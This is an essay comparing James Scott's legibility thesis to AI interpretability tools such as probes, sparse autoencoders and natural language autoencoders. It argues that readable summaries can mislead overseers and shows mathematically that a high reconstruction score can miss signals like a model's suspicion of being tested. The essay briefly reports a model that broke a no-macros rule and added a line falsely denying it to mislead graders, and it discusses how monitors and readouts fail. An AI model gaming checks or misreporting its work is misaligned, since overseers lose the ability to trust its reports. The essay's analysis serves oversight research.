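# James Scott's legibility thesis and AI interpretability: can a readable account of a model mislead its overseers?

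## Scott's claim and the tools that make a model readable

In political science, legibility means making something complex readable, and so manageable, from a distance. The American political scientist James C. Scott used the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to explain why many well-meant government schemes failed, some disastrously. Scott argued that officials must be able to read a place and its people to govern them, so they reduce forests, farms, cities and populations to a few standard categories. They then govern by those categories and, where they have the power, remake the land and the people to match.

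Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Its tools also turn something nobody can read, the millions of numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text, into scores, labels, diagrams or sentences. Developers have begun to consult these readouts when they audit a model before release. If Scott is right about states, people who judge a model by a readable account of it may run into the same trouble.

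### The German forest

The first chapter of Scott's book begins in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800, when officials had grown worried about a shortage of wood. Felling had badly thinned many of the old stands of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden. A shortage threatened the crown's revenue from its forests and might also drive peasants in search of firewood to mass poaching. The existing method of planning was crude. Foresters divided a forest into as many equal plots as a tree took years to mature and cut one plot a year. They assumed that equal areas held equal amounts of timber, which was often wrong.

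Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at something more exact. His assistants walked abreast through a carefully surveyed sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees in each class. The foresters used the sample to calculate the timber in the whole forest and, with some assumptions about prices, the revenue. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, held at each size, and checked their figures against real trees. This work produced a set of tables, arranged by size and age, that foresters could use to estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield.

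Up to this point nobody had changed the forest itself. But the tables described a standard tree growing under standard conditions, and the foresters now began to grow a forest of standard trees. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. At the limit, Scott writes, nobody would have to look at the forest at all, because the tables and maps in the forester's office would be enough. The forests never quite reached that limit, because storms, fires and awkward terrain spoiled the pattern, and villagers went on grazing their animals and taking firewood.

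A rotation, the time from planting to felling, could last eighty years, and the first one was a great success. Norway spruce is hardy, grows fast and sells well. In a uniform stand, a crew with little experience could do the work by following a few written rules, and logs of one width and length made yields easy to forecast and sell. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land. Foresters had at first planted spruce to restore exhausted mixed woods, but it was so profitable that few of them went back to mixed planting. By the end of the nineteenth century, the German method dominated the profession. The first rotation apparently also succeeded because the spruces were living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a very long time, but no one had entered this in the accounts.

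The trouble became clear in the second rotation. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce dropped by one or two site classes (grades of timber quality) within two or three generations, which meant a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. According to Scott, the worst cases led to a new German word, *Waldsterben*, or forest death.

The tables left out most of what had gone wrong. Crews had cleared away the underbrush, fallen trunks and standing dead trees that sheltered the insects, birds and mammals that helped build the soil. Without litter on the ground, the soil grew thinner and poorer. Trees of the same age and species were more likely to come down together in a storm, and the pests that specialise in spruce multiplied to epidemic numbers. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and raised ant colonies whose nests local schoolchildren looked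 after. The peasants had lost out much earlier. The old forest had given them grazing, fodder, thatch, bedding, resin and medicines, but these were never counted because they brought the crown little or no revenue.

### Legibility, mētis and the four claims

The nails, the tables and the straight rows made the forest legible. In Scott's sense, a thing is legible when someone at a distance can read and manage it through a few standard categories, and it matters who that someone is. In *The Trouble with the View from Above*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which works well for both. But several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so a caller who is bleeding to death needs to tell the ambulance dispatcher "Route 77". The number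 encodes less local knowledge than the names do, but a stranger can use it, and the essay does not oppose legibility as such.

Managing an old mixed forest had taken judgement, and the written routines of the new one reduced the need for it. Scott calls this sort of practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word usually translated as "cunning". People gain it by working in a particular place or at a particular craft, and they can hardly write it down as rules. For example, no set of instructions would get a beginner down the street on a bicycle on the first try. Another example is the advice, which legend credits to the Native American Squanto, to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. This rule adjusts to the local spring each year, while an almanac can only give a date. Scott suspects that even this saying simplifies a practice that relied on many overlapping signs.

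The German forest lost some of its soil life, part of an ecology that nobody fully understood. People who had worked in the forest also lost much of the scope to use their know-how. Only the know-how is mētis, because soil life is not knowledge.

Scott's thesis contains at least four claims, which the forest story combines. Here, the overseer is anyone who has to judge or manage something without following its inner workings.

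- Selection: the summary keeps only some of the thing. Beckmann's assistants recorded the size class of a tree and nothing about the moss, the woodpeckers or the villagers' goats.
- Substitution: the overseer acts on the summary as if it were the thing. Foresters planned their fellings from the yield tables.
- Remaking: someone changes the thing to fit the summary. Rows of same-age spruce replaced the mixed woodland because they were easier to count, tend and sell.
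- Loss: what made the thing work disappears without the overseer noticing. The soil began to fail when the deadwood went, and the damage became obvious only when the second planting grew badly.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The claim about selection is close to a truism, as Scott concedes, because almost any analysis needs some abstraction. If a forester used tables to plan for a forest that nobody had replanted, and planned badly as a result, that would be substitution without remaking. A forest could also be replanted without losing anything that mattered. Scott also regards simplification as an ordinary tool of government, as necessary to public welfare as to tyranny, and thinks that the great disasters needed further conditions.

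So each claim needs its own evidence when the subject is a neural network. Reading a model's internal numbers doesn't change the model, so the claim about selection can hold for interpretability even if the claim about remaking fails. Remaking can occur if the developer then trains the model until the readout looks right. A model may also adapt to being measured without anyone planning it, as French peasants adapted to a tax on windows and doors by building houses with fewer openings.

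### What there is to read in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, one token is chosen, and the process repeats. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. Any information the model has extracted from the text by a given layer, such as its language or the writer's mood, has to be somewhere in that layer's activations, because the later layers have little else to work from.

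A model's activations contain too many numbers for a person to read. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, one activation has 5,376 numbers, so a thousand-token text produces more than five million at a single layer.

A worse difficulty is that nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces. Early researchers examined single neurons, the smallest units of a network, hoping each would stand for one thing, but found that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept across many neurons. This is possible provided that only a few concepts are active at any moment.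 A concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers in the list, so it cannot be identified from any single number.

A model may also use concepts that a person would never think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Interpretability researchers have to decide what the units are before counting anything, whereas Beckmann's assistants could see where one tree stopped and the next began.

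### The tools

A probe is the nearest equivalent of Beckmann's nails. The researcher chooses a property in advance, for instance whether a request is harmful, collects activations from texts for which the answer is known, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the plainest version the classifier multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds a constant:

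$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

On Gemma-3-27B, such a probe has 5,377 parameters (*Beyond Linear Probes*, 2025), one weight for each number in the activation plus the constant. It turns an activation into a score that the overseer reads. Probes began as a way to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, because a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed and takes far less computation than having a second language model read the whole text.

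A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not need the property in advance. It is a small network in two parts. The first part converts an activation into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the second uses those strengths to rebuild the activation as a sum:

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

Each $d$ is a feature, one direction in a dictionary that the network learns during training, and each $a$ gives the strength of that feature in this activation. Training rewards the network for reconstructing the activation closely with few features. One dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries. The features come without names, so a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guesses what they have in common, and writes a label such as "chocolate in recipes". The overseer reads the list of labels for the active features.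 Sharkey and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses until someone has tested them, which an overseer can easily forget to do.

A list of features shows what is present at one point in the computation. To show how the model got from the prompt to its answer, researchers draw an attribution graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a "replacement model", in which learned features replace part of the computation in each layer. For a single prompt, they then draw a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature contributes to another. An arrow's weight is the strength of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. In one example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each running through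 features that promote the word's first letter.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes remain. The overseer finally sees a diagram of labelled boxes, each standing for a group of similar features. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the real one, even when the two produce the same output. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) is suitably guarded about the method, describing the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps that a model took.

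An activation verbalizer describes a model's activations to the overseer in sentences. The most common kind is the activation oracle, which Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, define as a language model trained to convert another model's activations into natural language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt with a question and a few placeholder tokens, and add the other model's activations into the oracle's own processing at the placeholders. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the other model had received, some had yes-or-no answers (such as whether a film review is positive), and some asked for the words just before or after the activation. In their illustration, a model playing Taboo hints at the word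 "tree" without saying it, and the oracle names the word from the activations. An overseer may want to ask a more important question, such as the one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026): "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The answer matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

For questions like that one, nobody has a stock of known answers to train on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), is trained without them. It pairs two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a text about an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both models are trained to bring the rebuilt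 numbers closer to the originals. The reasoning is that if an activation can be recovered from a text, the text must carry information about it, though how much a reconstruction score can guarantee is a separate, mathematical question.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. Readability comes mostly from the way the training starts. Before the main training, the team taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a passage breaks off. For each activation, the overseer gets four or five short passages, which can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's text suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to check the training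 data, where they found foreign prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The passages also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims, such as references to phrases that do not occur in the input text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) groups oracles and NLAs together as models that learn to map another model's internals to natural-language explanations. Their output is by far the easiest to read, but they also have the most capacity to add content that is not in the activation. A probe applies simple arithmetic to an activation and can add very little. The verbalizer in an NLA is a complete language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. Beckmann's assistants might have put the wrong nail in a tree,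 but they could not have used a nail to record a tree that did not exist.

### Who reads the output

The overseers closest to a model are the developer's own audit team, who decide whether it is fit for release and, if not, what to repair. Anthropic's team used NLAs for this work before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and again when auditing a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's text described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, a thought that appeared nowhere in the model's written output. Because an audit team has the model and the training data, it can check such a text by altering the prompt, drawing an attribution graph or searching for the examples that might have taught the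 behaviour, as Anthropic's team did with the Russian replies.

When monitoring a model in use, a developer can let a probe's score trigger a closer look at a conversation, or block it automatically with no person involved. The overseer can also be software during an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated agent, itself a language model, investigate a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim, and gave the agent NLAs among its tools.

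Outside evaluators must judge whether to believe a developer's safety claims, usually with less access to the model than the developer has. A regulator deciding whether to permit a product, demand changes to it or open an investigation may see only a written report of what the tools showed, and the tools' results are themselves summaries. Similarly, a treasury official had little more than the revenue estimate, while the assistants who walked the sample plot could see that the trees were sickly.

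## Scott's historical evidence, its critics, and the comparison with a model

Scott uses the German forest as a metaphor. It shows how selection, substitution, remaking and loss can follow one another, but a single case cannot show how often they do. The rest of his book adds many cases with very different outcomes. Some schemes led to millions of deaths, while others did little more than give people surnames.

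### Surnames and land surveys

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no fixed family name. Neighbours used a given name and, where that was not enough, added a trade, a place or the father's name. A tax collector from outside had more trouble telling people apart. Scott describes an English population in which 90 percent of the men were called John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard or Henry. The clerk therefore wrote a second name on the tax roll, and made one up if the man offered none. Many people probably never knew the second name recorded for them.

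These names existed only on paper until their bearers had a use for them. After Edward I clarified the rules for inheriting manorial land, taking the father's surname became part of an eldest son's claim to the holding, and the names clerks had invented began to last. People who had less to do with officials went longer without a surname. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound reports that in a Florentine census of 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

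Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, imposed surnames by decree in 1849. He sent local officials pages from an alphabetical catalogue of names to hand out, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Priests and officials could not accept documents that used any other name. Clavería expected the resulting list of taxpayers to cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year. But the new registers rarely recorded people's earlier names, so the state itself found it very hard to trace property and tax payments back past the change. Clavería had foreseen this problem but had not done enough to prevent it.

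Land surveys had heavier consequences. A cadastral map shows each plot in a district and its owner, so that the state can tax the owner. Villagers hardly needed one because they all knew who held the meadow by the river. Officials drew the map for strangers and recorded what mattered for the tax. A field recorded as wheat might also supply bedding straw, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms, which the officials knew about but ignored to keep the formula simple. In 1785 Austria chose to tax gross rather than net income from land. Gross income was much easier to calculate, but taxing it was somewhat less accurate and fair.

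Backed by law, the map also determined who owned what. Under the "permanent settlement" in British India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners with the right to sell, while millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary rights to the land and its produce. The surveys did harm, then, though they never caused a catastrophe like those Scott discusses later. In other places the map changed less than its makers hoped. Russian peasants might register their scattered strips as a single consolidated holding and then go on farming the strips.

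Scott does not conclude that states should stop counting. A government that cannot find its people cannot vaccinate all of them or tell whether a policy is working. Some official summaries also reveal things that nobody knew. The US Centers for Disease Control first identified toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS from reports from a network of sample hospitals. A doctor who saw only one or two of the patients would have had little chance of recognising a new disease.

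The same capacity can also be used to kill. In 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under Nazi occupation, produced a map of the city with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The occupiers used the map to guide the round-ups and eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott remarks that the same information could as easily have been used to feed them. In his replies to critics in Cato Unbound (2010), he calls legibility a capacity that is good or bad depending on its purpose.

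### Two disasters and four conditions

The book's main examples of rural disaster are Soviet collectivisation and the resettlement of Tanzanian farmers. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a long review by the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), summarises both. The Soviet state drove peasants into collective farms, where it could decide what they planted, set their real wages and take a large share of the grain. High estimates put the deaths at about ten million, and Scott thought new archival evidence had made those estimates more credible. The farms produced badly, but they gave Stalin the grain and political control of the countryside that he wanted.

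The Tanzanian scheme had kinder aims. President Julius Nyerere believed that scattered homesteads could never have schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity. Between 1973 and 1976 his government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages. Officials often chose sites close to all-weather roads, on land unfamiliar to the farmers or unsuited to their crops. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to watch for pests, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. Herders who had to bring their cattle to a single village ruined the pasture. The damage would have been greater if the state had been stronger and peasants had not run away, smuggled and dragged their feet.

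According to Scott, a full-scale disaster needs four conditions together. Officials must have made society legible enough to reorganise. They must also hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical faith that science and planning can redesign a society from top to bottom. The state must be authoritarian and willing to carry out the design by force. And civil society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war, a revolution or colonial rule. Scott thinks planners with the same faith could even spur reform where they had to negotiate with organised citizens.

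The four conditions explain how such plans came to be carried out. Scott argues separately that the plans failed because they suppressed, or made no room for, the informal habits and improvisation that any working farm, factory or city depends on. A plan needs these practices but cannot create them by itself. Official rules leave them out, so workers can nearly halt production just by following every rule, a tactic known as a work-to-rule strike.

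### The critics

In a 1999 review, David Laitin, a political scientist at Stanford, objected to how Scott chose his cases and called the book a product of "undisciplined history". An author who can draw on every country and century will easily find confirming examples, and Laitin thought Scott had made only minimal attempts to weigh the rest. DeLong suggests a counterexample from England's agricultural revolution, when systematic experiment and analysis taught people which crop rotations and soil additions would give high, lasting yields. Scott had also drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American regional development project, but cut it because the book was too long. That chapter would have been especially useful because it covered a high-modernist project in a democracy.

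Scott admits in his introduction that once you have made a pair of lenses, it is tempting to look at everything through them. This partly anticipates Laitin's complaint but does not answer it. Cases picked for their outcome can show that a mechanism exists and how it works in detail, but they cannot show how often a readable summary leads to trouble. For interpretability tools, that frequency has to come from experiments.

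In 2001 Russell Hardin, a professor of politics at New York University, argued that the collective farms failed because the incentives were wrong, not because the state neglected local knowledge. A peasant may know a field well and still have little reason to tend it if the state takes the harvest. The two explanations are hard to separate historically, because collectivisation took away both the peasants' say over the land and much of what they grew. If Hardin is right, Scott's deadliest example is poor evidence for the claim about loss.

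A frozen network, one whose parameters no longer change, gains nothing from how it is interpreted. But its overseers may have a lot at stake, since a developer that wants to release a model would rather see a reassuring summary than an alarming one. Scott also gives an example of this from the Vietnam War, when American commanders inflated the number of enemy dead because their superiors treated the body count as a measure of success.

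DeLong's main complaint is that Scott gives too little credit to earlier critics of central planning. From the 1930s on, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners must fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot and cannot be passed up a hierarchy. DeLong thinks this is also Scott's central argument, and notes that the book's index has six references to Hayek and none to Ludwig von Mises, who attacked central planning in 1920. He suspects that Scott kept his distance for fear of seeming to endorse free markets. Scott insists that markets flatten local variety just as states do, a claim DeLong calls "at best undemonstrated". Shoppers bought the hard, tasteless tomatoes that growers had bred for machine picking because the tomatoes were cheap. DeLong also sees mētis throughout modern business, from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to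 scan to the feel for a 747 that pilots acquire in simulators.

In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), the political scientist Henry Farrell took Scott's side. The forest was a commercial failure as much as a bureaucratic one, because the treasury and the timber market both wanted uniform trunks. Trade between strangers also needs standards to replace personal acquaintance, such as the international vocabulary for the stages of rot in fish. Bank managers used to know their borrowers, but lenders now rely on credit scores. This change allowed many more people to borrow but discarded knowledge, and Farrell thought it arguably contributed to the mortgage crash then under way. *Markets and Metis* (2024) describes the disagreement in similar terms: Hayek and Scott both worried about the knowledge that planners lose, but Hayek saw the price system as indispensable while Scott saw capitalist markets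 as another source of harmful simplification.

Farrell makes the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on the point that matters for AI. The problem Scott describes can arise in any large organisation that manages things at a distance, and most of the organisations that study the internals of models are companies.

In 2010 Scott conceded that standardisation can bring enormous gains in wealth and freedom, and asked critics to look at how much coercion it involves. Language is his example of a standard that nobody can really impose, because speakers keep changing it. At the other extreme, Dutch colonists in Batavia, on Java, classed a group of people as "Chinese" although they did not describe themselves that way. The colonists gave them separate courts, schools, police and headmen, and after about sixty years the group had adopted the identity.

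Scott also conceded that local practice can be oppressive. In the same debate in Cato Unbound, DeLong had described a sixth-century tenant named Anoup, who wrote to beg his landlord for mercy after his cattle died. The emperor Justinian could not see what happened in the countryside, where great landowners were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. This illegibility protected the landlord but hardly made Anoup freer.

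Scott also assumes that legibility serves whoever is at the centre. Farrell (2008), in *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, disagrees, drawing on John Brewer's history of the British state in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The excise office had remarkable powers, and its officers kept soapmakers' moulds locked up. Yet the government's statistics also gave its opponents evidence for their arguments. Makers of gold and silver wire used figures from the poor law to campaign for the repeal of a duty on their trade. Farrell adds that opponents can only use figures this way where there is public debate. Scholars were still arguing about Scott's book in 2021, when the journal *Polity* published several essays on it and further reflections by Scott.

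### Where a model differs from a forest or a village

Writers on AI have borrowed from Scott before. In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue that software began as a way to model the world and that people now reshape the world to suit the software. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare machine learning to bureaucracy and the market as a way of classifying people and allocating things among them. Both works describe technology making society legible, whereas in interpretability the model itself is sorted into categories. Scott's evidence comes from land and people, and there are four obvious reasons to doubt that it applies to models.

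Reading a frozen model does not change it, just as Beckmann's nails did not change the trees. But in Scott's human cases, people respond to the category. French peasants responded to the window tax because they had to pay it, and the "Chinese" of Batavia grew into their label because they had to live under it. A frozen network is not trained on the labels researchers give its features, so those labels cannot change it.

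Remaking therefore requires someone to act on the model. Training is the obvious way. Less visibly, a developer could build several versions and release the one with the most reassuring readout. This would change none of the versions, but the public would still get a model chosen to fit the summary.

A second difference is that no one has ever been able to follow a large model's computation directly. In Tanzania, officials who claimed a monopoly on useful knowledge overrode farmers who knew their soils. An interpretability researcher who mislabels a feature overrides no such expert. The disease reports in Atlanta are a closer parallel than the Tanzanian villages, since they added knowledge where there had been very little. Even so, a poor account of a model can be worse than none if it makes overseers careless. Overseers who know that a model is unreadable will presumably keep testing it,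 but they may stop if they have a convincing summary. Trials with real users could test whether this happens.

Researchers can also run experiments on a model that foresters could not run on a forest. The foresters' mistake took two plantings to show, but a researcher can run one prompt through two copies of a model, suppress a feature in one, and compare the answers the same afternoon. If the feature's label was wrong, the comparison may well reveal it. This ability to experiment is probably the strongest reason to expect interpretability to go better than scientific forestry.

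But it only helps people who have the model and think of the right experiment. A regulator who has only a written report cannot rerun anything. Even a developer can try only a tiny share of the texts the model will process in use, and will tend to look for what the existing labels suggest.

Finally, a model contains no villagers. If an auditor misreads an activation, no family loses its grazing, at least not directly, so much of what makes Scott's history grim is absent. But the villagers also provided a safeguard that a model lacks. Peasants who fled, poached or smuggled limited the damage, and their resistance was a sign that the plan did not fit. Mislabeling part of a network provokes no resistance that would reveal the error.

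Two of Scott's four conditions apply differently to a model. No state has had the power over its subjects that a developer has over a model's parameters, and nothing inside the model can organise against a bad plan. Resistance has to come from independent evaluators, courts, or users who report strange behaviour. Farrell's example of the wire makers is encouraging, because lobbyists used the government's own statistics to argue against a tax. If developers publish their readouts, outsiders can similarly use them to challenge a safety claim. If the readouts stay inside the company, legibility mainly serves the company, as Scott would have predicted.

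### Where the comparison holds

Interpretability tools, like tax maps, use categories that suit the reader. A developer trains a probe for "harmful request" because it has to decide which requests to block, whether or not the model separates requests the same way. The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary come from the model's activations, but their labels are in ordinary English because overseers read English. Scott quotes the historian Theodore Porter on the similar pressure on officials, who have a strong incentive to prefer measures that anyone can repeat over highly accurate ones.

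The final table also hides the judgement that went into it. Officials at the French statistics office told Porter that even trained coders classified up to 20 percent of occupations differently, but the published employment figures show only the categories. Similarly, the label "chocolate in recipes" doesn't show that it began as a guess. Another labeller, or other texts, might have produced a different phrase.

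It is also hard for people who rely on a set of categories to see what those categories leave out. A yield table had no column for deadwood, and a forester who worked only from the table could not notice the omission. A list of active features likewise has no entry for a concept that the dictionary never learned. For example, an overseer with a list of everyday arithmetic steps would have looked for the wrong thing in the small network that did clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform.

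Interpretability researchers have one advantage over Beckmann. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, so researchers can measure how much it fails to capture, which Beckmann could not have done for his forest. This measurement does not show what is missing.

Using several tools also helps with this. In Cato Unbound, Timothy Lee, a scholar of technology policy, argued that standards do less damage when they compete with other standards. A firm that grades its tomatoes more carefully can win customers who are tired of rubbery ones, but no firm can do this if the state has fixed the standard. An overseer can likewise run a probe, a feature dictionary and a verbalizer on the same activation and investigate where they disagree. If regulators or companies settle too early on one approved readout, they will lose that check. But agreement between tools is weaker evidence than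 it looks if the tools were all trained on similar texts or miss the same things.

The comparison is closest once people outside the research team use a summary. Officials in Scott's book, even honest ones, had to act on documents, and an error in a document could do more harm, and for longer, than a truth nobody had written down. A court accepted the deed and ignored who had grazed the field. A feature label may start with the proper caveats in a research team's notes, then become a sentence in a safety report, and then a reason to approve a product. At each step, fewer people can check it against the model.

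### What could stand in for mētis

The claim about loss depends on there being something valuable to destroy, which in Scott's account is often mētis. Mētis has two possible counterparts in AI, and they raise different worries.

The network's own computation is the more tempting comparison. Training builds it up through many small adjustments, and it works, but nobody can write it down as a set of rules. In this way it resembles the skill of riding a bicycle. If a developer retrained a model so that its internals fitted a tidy set of categories, some of this skill might disappear without the readout showing it, much as the accounts in Scott's cases didn't show the soil losing its fertility. Reading the internals without changing them cannot cause this loss. The comparison is also imperfect because the farmers in Scott's cases could have told the planners what was wrong if anyone had asked.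 A model can answer questions about itself too, but the overseer has to interpret those answers like any other output and cannot assume that they describe the computation correctly.

The other candidate for what Scott calls metis is the knowledge of people who test a model's behaviour by hand. Someone who has spent weeks talking to a model may learn which topics make it evasive, or which rewording of a request gets a different answer. Much of this would be hard to put into a report. It fits Scott's term better than the network's computation does, because it belongs to people, who acquire it by practice. It can also be lost even if the model doesn't change. Just as the new German forests could be worked by crews with less skill, a company that trusts its readouts may decide it needs fewer experienced testers.

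DeLong's objection also applies here. He points out that many of the skills whose loss Scott mourns came from earlier large-scale industry, so a new system can create practical knowledge as well as destroy it. Interpretability is already creating such knowledge to some extent. The NLA's text did not itself explain the fault in Claude's Russian replies, so Anthropic's team had to know that the training data was worth searching and recognise the mismatched examples when they found them. People who use verbalizers every day will presumably also learn which kinds of statement tend to be confabulated.

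So the tools need not reduce an audit team's mētis, and they may add to it. The danger is greater among managers and regulators who see the readouts but never work with the model. If they decide that a clean readout makes hands-on testing unnecessary, the testers will leave, and nobody will be left to challenge the next readout.

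## Mathematical arguments: what a good reconstruction score does not guarantee

An overseer deciding whether to trust a readout from a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder may look first at its reconstruction score. A few simple mathematical arguments show that a high score does not prove the readout is a good account of the activation, no matter how well training goes.

### How the score works

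Call the activation $h$, the NLA's text about it $z$, and the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild the activation $R(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared distance between $h$ and $R(z)$ as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

In words, subtract each rebuilt number from the original, square the differences, add them up, and average the result over many activations. The size of $L$ means little by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

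$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the text and guessing the average every time. FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than that guess. After the initial imitation stage, an NLA typically scores 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

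The formula compares only numbers, so false or garbled text can score well. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Text that repeated the prompt word for word could also score well, because the reconstructor could work out much of the activation from it, but the overseer would learn nothing new. The NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences, although their texts are under 500 tokens, too short to contain the longer prompts.

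An SAE's training objective uses the same squared distance. Delisle and Tan (2026) point out in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers judge SAEs mainly by variance explained and by how much removing a single feature degrades the model's performance. Any weakness in variance explained as a measure therefore affects both tools.

### What a score of 0.99 can miss

Suppose an activation consists of just two independent numbers. One encodes the topic of the conversation and has a variance of 99. The other is +1 when the model takes the conversation for a test and −1 when it takes it for real use, each half the time, which gives a variance of 1. Now suppose that the summary reports the topic exactly and leaves out the other number. The reconstructor's best guess for the missing number is its average, zero, which is always off by 1. The score is

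$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{1}{99 + 1} = 0.99$$

An overseer who compares a test with a real conversation on the same topic will read the same summary for both. A summary that reported only whether the model suspected a test would score 0.01, so if the summary has room for only one of the two, training will favour reporting the topic. The example assumes that the two numbers are independent. If the model mostly suspected a test when the topic was, say, blackmail, the overseer could partly infer the suspicion from the topic.

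The same arithmetic applies to any direction, because the error along one direction cannot be larger than the total error. If the FVE is $F$, a direction is guaranteed to leave some trace in the reconstruction only if it carries more than $1 - F$ of the variance. At an FVE of 0.7, a direction with as much as 30 percent of the variance could be missing entirely.

Delisle and Tan found a real case with nearly the same proportions. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few of the numbers at a few positions in the text. These can put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction carries a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ splits into two parts:

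$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, $w$ was about 0.999. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction, a share about 890 times as large as the share they missed overall. The main direction is probably of little use to an overseer, since earlier work found that massive activations can be much the same whatever the input.

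Delisle and Tan partly fixed this problem by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which cut the remaining error in Qwen by about a third. NLA training rescales every activation to length one, so a few very long activations cannot dominate the score. Some directions still vary much more than others, however.

A direction with only 1 percent of the variance may still matter to the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two properties, an easy one that a weighted sum could detect and a hard one that needed a more complicated calculation. The network got both right on new inputs, and its last step handled both in the same way. But in the layer just before that step, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent,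 partly because the network had learned the easy property first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, warns that SAEs may neglect features that matter to the computation, because squared error favours features with high variance.

A low-variance direction can still be easy to read. In the two-number example, a probe trained to detect suspicion of a test would be right every time, because it could give the topic a weight of zero. But the overseer would first have to think of looking for suspicion, and SAEs and NLAs are meant to make that unnecessary.

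### When the wrong dictionary scores better

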